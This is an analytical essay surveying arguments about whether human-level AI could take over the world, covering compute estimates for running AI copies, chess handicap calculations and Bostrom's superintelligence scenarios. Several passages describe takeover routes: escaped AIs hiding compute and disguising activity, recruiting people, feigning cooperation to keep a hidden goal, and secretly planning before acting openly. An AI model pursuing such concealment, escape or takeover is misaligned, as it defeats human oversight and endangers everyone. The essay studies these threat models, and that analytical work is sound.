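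*AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, centres on a similar comparison. They accept that AIs will surpass humans at hacking, programming and much of science. They call these goals "short-term", because people can judge each piece of work when it is finished, and distinguish them from "long-term" goals such as running a country well or taking over the world. To take control, they argue, an AI would need long-term goals and would also have to be much more powerful than humans who use AIs with short-term goals. They doubt that any AI would be that much more powerful.

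Barak and Edelman's main reason is that the world is unpredictable. A sophisticated weather model predicts the next few days far better than a simple rule does, but its advantage shrinks as the forecast extends, and eventually it does no better than the average for the time of year. They expect the same limit in politics and business, where the outcome depends on many people who are themselves hard to predict. Beyond a certain point, they think, more intelligence does not improve predictions. They imagine one company run by an AI and another run by a human with AI engineers and advisers, and expect the AI chief executive to have only a small advantage, if any.

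They support this with tests that Swedish men took when they entered the army. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored only 0.85 above average, although they earned three times as much, and members of parliament scored 0.7 above. Barak and Edelman argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders should come from the top 0.1%, or about three standard deviations above average.

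These figures count against the view that a very clever AI would automatically rise to the top, but they are less reassuring about human-level AI. If scores are normally distributed, about one man in five would score at least as high as the average chief executive of a large company. Nearly all of those men don't run large companies, so the chief executives must differ in other skills, in luck, or in the position they hold. An AI of the same ability might need only the position, which its owners could give it. The scores are also little evidence about minds well outside the human range, because no such minds were tested.

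Barak and Edelman add that long-range planning is hard to learn. Suppose a system in training gets a reward only at the end of a sequence of actions, and each action has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end. It reaches the reward 36% of the time with 20 actions, but only about once in 28,000 tries with 200. A chess program can make up for this by playing millions of games and going back to any position it likes, but an AI learning to plan in politics can't replay a decade of events.

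Developers have found ways around at least part of this problem. Barak and Edelman took their examples from GPT-3, a language model that wrote short passages of text, but the agents involved in the Hugging Face break-in ran for several days. That is still far short of the years a political campaign might need, so the argument about training is now weaker but not refuted.

The argument about foresight has a different problem, which is that a good plan does not have to predict everything. Someone who wants power can gather money and allies without knowing exactly how they will be useful, then respond to events as they occur. If neither side can see more than a month ahead, the side that makes better use of each month may still win. One reader of the essay also observed that an AI would need only one strategy that works, whereas Barak and Edelman would have to show that every strategy fails.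 But a human-level AI would plan about as well as its opponents, so anyone arguing that it could take over would have to show that it had some other advantage, such as speed or numbers.

It is also uncertain how long humans with tools can keep up. According to Barak and Edelman, teams of humans and chess engines consistently beat engines playing alone in the 1990s and 2000s. They know of no major tournament of this kind since the program AlphaZero taught itself chess and engines then became much stronger. They presume that the humans would now add nothing to their teams. If the same thing happened in cyber defence, people could be safe only by letting their AIs make the decisions.

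Those AIs would then have to be trustworthy. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *AI will change the world but won't take it over* described how an AI could acquire an arbitrary long-term goal during training, then behave exactly as its developers wanted so that further training would not alter the goal. It would look like one of Barak and Edelman's harmless short-term systems. As a partial remedy, Barak and Edelman suggest extracting useful components from a long-term system and using only those. This would help only if the components were nearly as capable as the whole system and people could tell which parts they had extracted.

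### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish an AI's capability, or what it can do, from its power, or how much it can change its surroundings. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation of their joint work, Narayanan divides the path from an invention to its effects on society into four stages. Researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, individuals begin to use them, and society gradually adapts. Language models, for example, are a method, and a code editor that uses one is a product. Methods can improve enormously while the later stages proceed at their usual speed.

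Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Their example of a slow institution is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology even though failing to modernise is very expensive. They pay little attention to whether AIs will soon improve themselves, because a much cleverer AI would face the same institutions.

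Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the risks of AI arise when people deploy it, which leaves time to act after a new capability appears. The Hugging Face break-in is a counter-example, because the models did the damage while OpenAI was still testing them. They could reply that connecting a model to tools is already a form of deployment, and that the damage stayed within limits that other people could enforce. But if connecting a model to tools counts as deployment, then deployment can follow development very quickly, perhaps before anyone outside the company knows that the model exists.

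Slow adoption is also a weaker barrier to an attacker than to a business. A hospital takes years to adopt a new system partly because it has to train staff, follow regulations and avoid harming patients. An AI trying to break into the hospital's computers could ignore all of this. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay replying to Narayanan and Kapoor, makes the broader objection that gradual effects do not show that a technology resembles earlier ones. It accepts that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but argues that it is deeply wrong to treat AI as merely a new tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs.

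Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think good forecasters already extract most of the useful information in the available data, whereas chess rewards enormous amounts of calculation.

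The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI transforms the world very quickly, objected that human brains evolved on the savannah, where nothing selected for accurate political forecasts. He thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if people had reached the limit of what is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they meant what people can do with polling, training and software, not with their brains alone. This ability improves as those aids do, including with the help of AI.

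Even if both predictions are correct, they may rule out few ways of taking over. Persuading people to act against their interests is harder than what most takeovers would require. An AI could pay people to do things that were individually harmless, or lie to them about what they were doing, as fraudsters do. It also would not need to forecast an election better than the experts if it could read the candidates' email.

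Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's position is about what people ought to do. They write that the limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" external to it, and call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction". This makes it a weak guarantee, because if companies gave AIs broad control over money and computers for profit, the limits would disappear without the AIs having to overcome them.

In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi make a related argument. They say the debate about AGI rests on myths at least 20 years older than language models. They expect the future to come from a messy collision between imperfect technology and imperfect societies, which no picture of an all-powerful machine captures, and they think the consequences are impossible to predict. That unpredictability is a reason to distrust any detailed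 story of a takeover, but not a reason to be confident that one won't happen. A human-level AI also wouldn't need to be all-powerful to take control.

### Chess with a handicap

History rarely lets us separate the value of skill from the value of resources, but chess does, because a stronger player can start with fewer pieces. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the EA Forum, considers how AlphaZero, which easily beats grandmasters when both sides start with the same pieces, would do with fewer. It estimates AlphaZero's strength at about 3,500 on Elo, the usual chess rating scale, and the value of a pawn at about 200 points.

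These figures allow a rough calculation. The best human players are rated a little over 2,800, and the grandmaster title normally requires 2,500. By convention, a knight is worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. Let *d* be AlphaZero's lead in rating points, minus 200 for every pawn's worth of material it gives up. Its expected share of the points is then

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

| AlphaZero starts without | Expected score against a 2,800 player | Expected score against a 2,500 player |
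|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 99.7% |
| A pawn | 95% | 99% |
| A knight | 64% | 91% |
| A rook | 15% | 50% |
| A queen | 0.2% | 1% |

On these assumptions, the best humans could compete with AlphaZero if it gave them a knight and would usually win if it gave them a rook. The percentages are calculated from ratings rather than taken from matches, so they could be some way off. A pawn is unlikely to be worth exactly 200 points at every level of play, and the ninth pawn's worth of material may not matter as much as the first. An engine designed for handicap games might also do better than its rating implies. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, whereas an engine that expected human mistakes could set traps and avoid simple positions where the extra piece would win easily.

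The calculation still gives a rough idea of how far skill can compensate for missing material. A lead of 700 rating points, which makes a game with equal material almost hopeless for the human, offsets a deficit of three and a half pawns. Superhuman skill can make up for a moderate lack of resources but not for an extreme one. A human-level AI would not have such a lead. A player who is only as good as the opponent can expect to score 24% when a pawn down and 3% when a knight down, and a single human-level AI opposing the world's governments would be at a much greater disadvantage than that.

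Chess differs from the real world in ways that could make this comparison misleading in either direction. Mind Matters (2021) quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who calls games "a very, very unusual thing", and points out that chess players can see all the pieces on both sides. In the real world, an AI would have to plan without knowing what its opponents had or intended. That would hurt the AI, but secrecy could also help it. Chess players know they are in a game, whereas an AI could spend months preparing before humans knew there was a contest.

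The fixed rules of chess matter even more, because a player who begins without a rook can't get it back or recruit the opponent's pieces. An AI with few resources could try to gain more before it challenged anybody, and if it were good at this, its initial handicap might not last. But humans can also do things that chess forbids, such as bringing in more players, changing the rules, or turning off the computer their opponent is running on. Chess is therefore reasonable evidence that skill can make up for only a limited shortage of resources, but poor evidence about how large that shortage could be in a takeover.

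### Whether the limits apply to a group

Nearly all of these arguments compare one AI with one person. The most important reply is that there would be many AIs, because a developer that has trained one can run copies of it. A hundred thousand people built the atomic bomb, and a hundred thousand human-level AIs might do comparable intellectual work. This reply is consistent with Grace's claim that greater intelligence will not produce the achievements of a whole society unless the AI is itself "a society-scale entity", since a large enough group of copies might be one.

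Having many copies of an AI could also remove some of the obstacles that stopped human conquerors. A commenter on *How dangerous is human-level AI?* noted that a ruler has to prevent soldiers from stealing supplies, joining the enemy or staging a coup. If the copies were completely loyal, which is a large assumption, their leader could avoid these problems, perhaps by placing copies only in the most critical positions and using humans for the rest.

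Grace answers the argument from numbers by pointing out that large and powerful groups already exist. Corporations pursue goals, seek power and do things that no individual could, and their interests differ from those of the public. The standard argument for AI takeover, applied to corporations, would seem to show that they will take over the world. Corporations cause real problems, but people mostly keep them under control.

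The comparison is useful, but Grace herself mentions a weakness in it, which is that corporations consist of humans. Employees can refuse orders, talk to journalists or leave for a competitor, and a company that set out to overthrow the government would need thousands of them to do none of these things. A corporation of AI copies might lack this safeguard, but it would still depend on outsiders for electricity and equipment, and rival organisations would still have reasons to oppose it.

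In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) hold that most of Grace's objections have answers elsewhere or disappear with a slight change to the argument. They argue that the first AI to exceed human ability need not be able to defeat humanity, because developers will keep building more capable systems, and eventually one system or a group of them will be able to. This may be right, but it replaces the claim that human-level AI would be enough with a claim about what comes later.

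Grace thinks the answer depends on how much thinking AIs can do in total and how much of it they devote to gaining power. If all the world's AIs combined were only slightly more capable than von Neumann, they probably couldn't take over, but they probably could if they were as capable as a million copies of present-day civilisation. The first human-level AIs would fall somewhere between these extremes, depending largely on how many copies the available chips could run.

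## The case that many human-level AIs would be enough

Many copies of a human-level AI might be able to take over the world even if one copy could not. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that enough of them could defeat all of humanity without any of them being smarter than a person. By "defeat" he meant that the AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, which is much the same as takeover.

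### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky asks readers to suppose, without arguing for it, that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs that coordinate to overthrow humanity. He sets aside whether AIs would want power and whether copies in different companies would trust one another, and asks only what would happen if they did.

Training an AI takes far more computing than running it, so a company that had just trained the first human-level AI would already have the computers to run many copies. Karnofsky estimates several hundred million, which is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

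The copies could earn money by doing the work of highly paid professionals, such as scientists, software engineers or financial traders, and use it to rent computers to run more copies. Others could look for ways to run on less hardware. Karnofsky thinks this could quickly lead to billions of AIs, with a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one. He concludes that if something with human skills and a population comparable to humanity's aims to disempower humanity, we have a "civilization-level problem".

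Karnofsky compares the AIs to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Most people would find that alarming, even though the attackers could not touch anything on Earth. An important difference is that the AIs would be running on their victims' computers. Karnofsky accepts that being able to unplug servers would make a takeover harder for the AIs to carry out. But he expects a large population of AIs to find somewhere safe from shutdown, for instance by recruiting people to rent property for them or by disguising their activity on a company's own servers.

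Two of Karnofsky's answers to objections are reasonable if the AIs cooperate, but much weaker if they don't. Some people expect a balance of power, because many companies and governments would have AI. Karnofsky answers that if the AIs side with each other, the relevant comparison is between the total resources of AIs and those of humans, and the AIs that people had counted on for defence would be on the other side. Others expect small incidents to give people enough warning. He agrees that there would probably be some incidents, but points out that revolutions can go from calm to fighting very quickly, because potential rebels avoid doomed attacks and wait until they can act together.

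People might instead decide to run very few human-level AIs. Karnofsky thinks this would be dangerous too, because most of the world's computers would then be available to any AI that escaped. He quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's description of such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI could break into some servers, copy itself, recruit a few people and start renting more computers, and to outsiders it might look like an ordinary trading firm. So even if companies ran only a few copies, many more could exist.

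### The arithmetic behind 300 million copies

Karnofsky based his figures on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which used comparisons with biological brains to estimate how much computing a transformative AI would need. He assumed that the first human-level AI would arrive around 2036, that training it would take 10^30 arithmetic operations, and that each copy would need 10^14 operations per second to run. The computing used for training could then run a single copy for

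10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so this is about 317 million years for one copy, or one year each for 317 million copies. Karnofsky rounds it to 300 million.

Both inputs are very uncertain. The compute assumed for running each AI is about a tenth of the report's central estimate, and using the central estimate instead would reduce the answer to about 32 million. Karnofsky says the report's central assumptions, taken together, would give a higher number than his, because they imply that human-level AI arrives later and takes a larger training run.

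The company could spread these 317 million copy-years of work over time in different ways. If training had taken 100 days, the same computers could run nearly 1.2 billion copies at once for the next 100 days. Copies don't sleep or take holidays, so one that runs continuously works about four times as many hours as a full-time employee. At that rate, 317 million copy-years would amount to about 1.3 billion years of human work.

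The number of copies depends heavily on when human-level AI is assumed to arrive. Developers have been using more computing for each generation of models, so if human-level AI arrives early, it will probably come from a smaller training run, and the computers used for that run will support fewer copies. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, expected the leading company to finish a training run of about 4 × 10^27 operations in early 2026. By Karnofsky's figure for the computing needed to run each copy, that would be enough to run about 1.3 million copies for a year. This is roughly the workforce of one large city, and far too few to rival humanity by numbers alone.

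### Later estimates

Karnofsky counted copies of a hypothetical AI, while Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy with the computers it had in 2025. Epoch based its estimate on tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. It estimated from OpenAI's hardware and ChatGPT's traffic that GPT-5 generated about 19 trillion tokens a day.

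Epoch AI used two methods to convert OpenAI's tokens into an equivalent number of human workers. People think at about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. If a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a human one, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 80 million workers. But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, so a full day's work would take 800,000 to 8 million. That lowers the estimate to between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined these results into a median estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval of 400,000 to 300 million.

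Epoch AI also divided OpenAI's computing power by an estimate for the human brain, which is closer to Karnofsky's method. OpenAI could use about 10^25 operations a day to run its models. If a brain needs 10^15 operations per second, that is enough for only about 100,000 workers, some 70 times fewer than the median estimate based on tokens. (Epoch AI describes the gap as 500 times, which doesn't match its own figures.) Karnofsky's lower estimate of the computing each worker needs would raise the number to about 1.2 million. Nobody knows how many operations a brain performs, so the estimate from tokens seems more useful, at least for tasks where a model's token use has been measured.

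The 7 million figure is the number of people it would take to match OpenAI's models on tasks the models could already do. GPT-5 could not have replaced 7 million employees, because most jobs include some tasks it could not do.

One of Karnofsky's readers checked his conclusion in a different way. The computing used to train a language model is enough, very roughly, to generate as much text as the model learned from. The size of the model makes little difference, because a larger one uses more computing per token both to train and to run. The reader had been suspicious of the conclusion and largely accepted it after this check, but expected the number of copies to level off when developers ran short of new text. The number of copies now depends less on the supply of text, because developers also train models by having them attempt problems, which takes a great deal of computing but no new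 text. As a rough example, if developers train a model on 30 trillion tokens and a human worker gets through 60 million in a year of 250 working days, the computing used for training would supply about 500,000 years of human work.

The first AIs to reach a high level of ability may also be unusually expensive to run, because models can often do better by thinking for longer. *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*, an online post, considers AIs that match top human experts but cost ten times as much per hour. In its example, an expert costs $300 an hour and a leading company has $15 million worth of computing an hour. At $3,000 an hour each, the company could run 5,000 AIs. Since each AI works four hours for every hour a person works, they would do the work of 20,000 experts.

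The scarcity could plausibly last three months or less, according to the post. GPT-4o mini came out only a year and a half after GPT-4, but was roughly 100 times cheaper and perhaps about as capable overall. If costs fell 50-fold in a year, 20,000 human equivalents would become a million. But by the time expert-level AIs were plentiful, the same company could probably also run a smaller number of AIs well beyond human level, so a world with hundreds of millions of human-level AIs and nothing better might never exist.

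Dean's forecast is mostly about that later stage. He expected that by the end of 2027 the leading company would use 6% of its computing to run about 1 million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, although one of his tables gives 600,000. A million copies at that speed would have as much thinking time as 50 million people who never slept. But these AIs would be superintelligent, and the company could run so many partly because earlier AIs had made models much cheaper to run. His average for all of 2027 is lower, at about 300,000 copies and 20 times human speed.

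Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a well-known version of the same idea in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expected that the computers used to train a powerful AI could also run millions of copies of it, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and called the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". This is a stronger assumption than Karnofsky's, because Amodei's AIs would have exceptional ability as well as numbers and speed. Even if they could take over the world, the same number of AIs with the ability of ordinary professionals might not be able to.

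| Estimate | What it counts | Number | Ability of the AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Copies that could run for a year on the computing used for training, around 2036 | 300 million | Human level |
| Epoch AI, from tokens | Workers OpenAI could deploy in 2025 | 7 million (400,000 to 300 million) | Only tasks that AI could already do |
| Epoch AI, from the brain | Workers OpenAI could deploy in 2025 | 100,000 | Only tasks that AI could already do |
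| *Inference compute scaling* | Human equivalents at a leading company, around 2027 | 20,000 | Top human experts |
| Dean | Copies doing AI research at the leading company, end of 2027 | 1 million, at 50 times human speed | Superintelligent |

The largest estimate in the table is 15,000 times the smallest. Much of the difference arises because the estimates assume different amounts of computing and different levels of ability, so they conflict less than they appear to. The most important unknown is how much computing a human-level AI would need to do a day's work, which will be hard to measure until one exists.

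### What the computers of 2026 could run

Computing has grown quickly since these estimates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures it in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip that can do about 10^15 operations per second. OpenAI had about 1.74 million at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million. OpenAI's total had roughly quadrupled in each of the two previous years, and the company has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025. It used about half of its computing in 2025 to run models.

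Epoch AI's figure of 7 million workers was based on about 480,000 H100 equivalents. If OpenAI quadruples its computing again in 2026 and uses half of it to run models, it will have about 3.5 million H100 equivalents running them by the end of the year. At the same ratio, that is enough for roughly 50 million workers. But this assumes that newer models need no more computing for a day's work than GPT-5 did. If they need ten times as much, the number of workers falls to 5 million.

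The cost-based method gives much lower numbers. Spending $50 billion a year comes to about $5.7 million an hour. That buys the equivalent of about 7,600 human experts if the AI costs ten times as much as an expert, or 760,000 if it costs a tenth as much.

None of these populations is close to the 5 billion people of working age, so Karnofsky's argument requires the copies to multiply. They could do this by renting or stealing computers, but the world's supply of hardware limits how many copies could run. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), about 16 million H100 equivalents were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025, and the five best-equipped developers probably used less than half of them. At GPT-5's rate, all 16 million could support about 230 million workers. If the world's stock triples in 2026, as it did in 2025, the limit will rise to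 about 700 million.

A company whose AI could do any remote job might well get hold of much of this hardware, since it could outbid anyone who earned less from each chip. To run billions of AI workers, it would need either many more chips or models that need much less computing power. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI argues that once the leading developers have taken up the existing supply, they can't keep quadrupling their computing power for long unless AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Karnofsky would presumably reply that hundreds of millions of skilled AI workers would speed up growth that much. More efficient models could increase the number of workers faster than new chips could. With a 20-fold improvement in efficiency, the computers that could support 230 million workers would support 4.6 billion.

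The same figures give a rough idea of how large a population an escaped AI could hide. At GPT-5's rate, a thousand workers need about 70 H100 equivalents and a million need about 70,000. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on computing in 2025 and had roughly a million H100 equivalents on average, so each cost about $16,000 for the year. A thousand workers would therefore cost about $1 million a year, which could pass for a small company's budget, while a million would cost about $1 billion, which is much harder to explain. Hardware is also scarcer than in Karnofsky's picture of dry tinder, since tight supply raised rental prices by around 30% in 2026.

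### Whether numbers and speed can replace ability

More copies help only with problems that numbers can solve. Suppose a takeover depends on an insight that each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of finding. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one of a million copies finds it is

1 − (1 − 10^−6)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

With 3 million copies, the chance that at least one finds the insight rises to 95%. But copies of one model have the same knowledge and similar habits of thought. If they all fail in the same way, a million of them are no more likely to find the insight than one. In reality, the copies are probably somewhere between independent and identical. If a million copies were only as varied as a thousand independent thinkers, their chance would be 0.1%. Giving the copies different information and instructions would increase the variety, though it is hard to know by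 how much.

The AI copies would also have to recognise the right idea. Suppose each of the million copies proposes one idea, only one idea is correct, and a test wrongly approves one bad idea in a thousand. About a thousand bad ideas will pass along with the good one. This hardly matters when the copies are looking for a flaw in a computer program, because they can try each attack on a copy of the program. It matters much more when they are choosing a human ally or deciding when to strike, because the only reliable test is to go ahead, and a failure could alert everyone.

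A 1999 chess game gives some idea of how much numbers can make up for a lack of individual brilliance. Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, played over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from several strong young players. The crowd played far better than its average member would have alone, but Kasparov won. Voting is a crude way to combine people's abilities, and AIs could probably organise themselves better. Still, anyone who argues that numbers would be enough has to explain how the copies would combine their work.

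The best mix of stronger and weaker AIs depends on the task. One reply to *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* gives the example of top-quality AIs that cost ten times as much as a person and moderately good ones that cost a hundredth as much as a person. A company could then have a thousand moderately good AIs for the price of one top-quality AI. The thousand would be better at searching software for flaws or talking with potential recruits, while the top-quality AI might be better at planning the whole campaign.

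An AI that thinks 50 times faster than a person has about seven weeks of thinking time each day. That would be an enormous advantage in a cyberattack, where defenders need hours to understand what is happening, but it would not help with a problem the AI could not solve at any speed. One participant in an online discussion observed that a chicken's brain running 10,000 times faster would not be a superhuman intelligence.

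Faster thinking also doesn't shorten other delays. If a weapons project normally takes nine months of thinking and three months of waiting for experiments, a 50-fold increase in speed cuts the thinking to less than a week but leaves the waiting unchanged, so the project finishes a little under four times as fast. Extra copies could shorten the wait if they had enough laboratories to run experiments side by side, but not if each experiment depended on the result of the one before.

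Running copies faster also means running fewer of them on the same chips. In one of Dean's examples, a thousand specialised chips could run either 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each or 1,000 copies at 1,350. The second option makes each copy 30 times as fast but cuts total output by a factor of about 15, because chips work more efficiently when they serve many copies at once. Multiplying the largest possible number of copies by the highest possible speed therefore overstates what the hardware can do.

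### Turning work into power

Even if the copies could do the work of hundreds of millions of people, they might not be able to turn that work into wealth and weapons quickly. The world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff. A company that gained 100 million workers in a year would have to divide up the work, stop them from duplicating or undoing each other's efforts, and check the results. AI managers could do much of this, and companies might learn how as they adopted weaker AIs, but nobody has run an organisation that large.

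Karnofsky's expectation that each copy could earn as much as a highly paid person is also doubtful. A good trader makes money by noticing something before other traders do, so the hundred-millionth trader would add almost no profit. Discoveries are a better source of income, but many take years to become products. A new medicine needs trials and approval, and has typically taken 10 to 15 years to reach patients. A new machine needs prototypes, materials and a factory. The company could borrow against its discoveries in the meantime, and AIs planning a takeover could ignore regulators, but they would still have to wait for someone to build things.

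Governments would probably become involved long before then. Karnofsky mostly describes a company that runs its AIs for profit. If a country saw a rival about to gain 300 million skilled workers, it might try to steal the model, cut off the supply of chips or even attack the data centres. This could stop the AI population from growing. But frightened governments could also help the AIs by putting them in charge of weapons and building heavily defended sites for them to run on. Far fewer AIs might then be enough, because people would already have given them the access that Karnofsky's AIs use their numbers to get.

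When one reader doubted that the AIs would trust each other enough to act together, Karnofsky replied that this was outside the scope of his argument. He told another that he would be extremely nervous if the AIs' failure to coordinate were the main thing keeping people safe. A third reader asked how a population of human-level AIs would differ from a human population with different goals, as when civilisations collide. Karnofsky thought the situations were quite similar, and pointed out that such collisions have often been disastrous for the losing side.

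Another reader compared the AIs to a large population of slaves and noted that slave revolts have usually failed. The main exception is Haiti, where enslaved people far outnumbered everyone else and won their independence after 13 years of war. This supports Karnofsky's view that numbers matter, but the first human-level AIs would be a minority, as the defeated rebels were.

Present-day countries pose a harder problem for the argument. India and China each have about 1.4 billion people, with armies, factories and nuclear weapons, and neither could take over the world. Unlike India's people, 300 million AIs could all be as skilled as India's best professionals, would share one aim if Karnofsky's premise is right, and might multiply in number within a year. They could also be working inside the companies and governments they meant to overthrow. But they would begin without territory or soldiers,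 and people could switch off the hardware they ran on. Numbers alone would not overcome those disadvantages, so the argument depends at least as much on the AIs' unity, their rapid growth and the access that people give them.

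## The case that human level would be a brief stage before superintelligence

In Karnofsky's scenario, AIs multiply without ever becoming cleverer than people. Other writers doubt that such a world would last long enough to matter. In a talk excerpted in *Nick Bostrom TED talk*, a post by CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies threats to humanity's survival, Bostrom compares AI progress to a train that "doesn't stop at humanville station". He says AI will reach the intelligence of a mouse after many years of hard work, that of a chimpanzee after many more, and that of a "village idiot" after more still. A few moments later, it will pass Ed Witten, one of the world's leading physicists.

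Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, take a similar view and mostly avoid the phrase "human-level". *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, on the book's website, notes that chess programs didn't reach human level on an exact day, but had passed it by the time they could crush the world champion. Yudkowsky and Soares instead distinguish superhuman AI, which is better overall than the smartest individuals but perhaps only mildly, from superintelligence, with which no person or group could compete in anything important. In the book's takeover story, the AI starts only mildly superhuman. They call superintelligence "plausibly overkill" for causing human extinction, so they don't think people would be safe before it arrived.

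Bostrom's train metaphor combines two claims, that AI progress won't stop at human level and that it will pass through the human range quickly. The evidence for the two claims is quite different.

### Three ways to exceed human thinking

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes three forms that a superintelligence could take, which an online reading group summarised in *Superintelligence 5*. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, only faster. His example is a detailed simulation of a human brain on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, according to a passage in *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. (A thousand years is about 8.8 million hours, which would take it 8.8 hours.)

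A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and improves by adding members or organising them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as chimpanzees can't do algebra.

Working faster is usually more useful than adding workers. The reading group's summary gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone who worked ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once would be only a bit faster than one. A group does better when its members know different things, but copies of one AI would largely lack that advantage.

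Some problems might be beyond a group of any size. Bostrom describes such problems in a passage that appears in Pollock's notes on *Superintelligence*. Their parts all depend on one another and nobody can check their steps separately, so a loosely connected group can't divide them up. He suggests that some kinds of strategic thinking may be like this. Planning a takeover could well be one of them, since a plan to deceive several governments only works if all its parts fit together.

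But Bostrom also thinks that each form of superintelligence could eventually create the others. A large group of AIs that couldn't plan a takeover might still be able to design an AI that could. He calls this "indirect reach", as opposed to "direct reach", which is what a system can do as it is.

He is confident that machines can far surpass people because of differences in hardware. Electronic components work about ten million times faster than neurons and exchange signals about two million times faster, and a computer can be much larger than a brain. These ratios show plenty of room above human level, but they compare components rather than whole minds. A language model needs an enormous number of operations to produce each word, so Amodei and Dean expected AIs to think tens of times faster than people, not millions.

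### Superpowers and the takeover scenario

According to *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, Bostrom also picks out six "superpowers" that would matter most to an AI that wanted to control the world.

| Superpower | What an AI could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategising | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
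| Social manipulation | Escaping human control and gaining support |
| Hacking | Stealing computers, money and infrastructure |
| Technology research | Creating weapons and surveillance |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to pay for a takeover |

An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined, so a single human-level AI would have none of the six. The standard is much higher than the one for Sotala's "crucial capabilities", which only have to be enough to cause major damage. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were good at hacking, but they would have had to outdo all the world's security companies and intelligence agencies together to have the hacking superpower.

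An AI might need only one superpower at first, because it could use that one to acquire others. An AI that was superhuman at AI research, for example, could give itself social skills. Members of the reading group disagreed about how far this would work for an AI that could only trade shares. One worried that it might accumulate trillions of dollars and give its owners dangerous power. Another replied that people would close the stock markets, or make traders sign paper forms in person, before they let anyone become that dominant. The reply seems right about trading, because a trader's wealth depends on other people honouring it. It is less reassuring about hacking or weapons research, which don't need anyone's consent.

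Bostrom's takeover scenario has four phases:

1. Researchers build a "seed AI", which gradually becomes better at helping to improve itself.
2. The AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement. This sets off an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates because AI is doing the research, and the AI may develop any superpowers it still lacks.
3. It works out a robust long-term plan in secret. It pretends to be cooperative, and escapes from human control if it needs to.
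4. It carries out the plan openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove any opposition.

The scenario has no separate phase for human-level AI. The AI would pass human level at some point before or during the intelligence explosion, and it would make no open move until it was far more capable. The scenario therefore shows only that a patient human-level AI would have no need to try to take over, and leaves open whether it would fail if it did try. It also assumes that the AI can wait without losing its chance, which might not be true if its developers were likely to replace it or change its goals.

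Bostrom also imagines a civilisation that is united, patient, careful about threats to its survival and free of opponents. He concludes that present-day human abilities would be enough for such a civilisation to take over much of the reachable universe. On this view, humanity's main obstacles are its divisions and its lack of foresight. A united group of human-level AIs would avoid the divisions, but it would still have opponents, and the AI in Bostrom's AI takeover scenario uses superintelligence to defeat them.

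### The comparison with chimpanzees

The best-known evidence that a modest gain in intelligence can bring a huge gain in power comes from human evolution. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, also on Yudkowsky and Soares's website, points out that chimpanzee and human brains have the same main parts. The wiring differs somewhat, and people have a more developed prefrontal cortex, but the biggest difference is that human brains are three or four times larger. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, without suddenly gaining a new part for engineering, yet people have been to the moon, while chimpanzees still use tools as simple as stones for cracking nuts.

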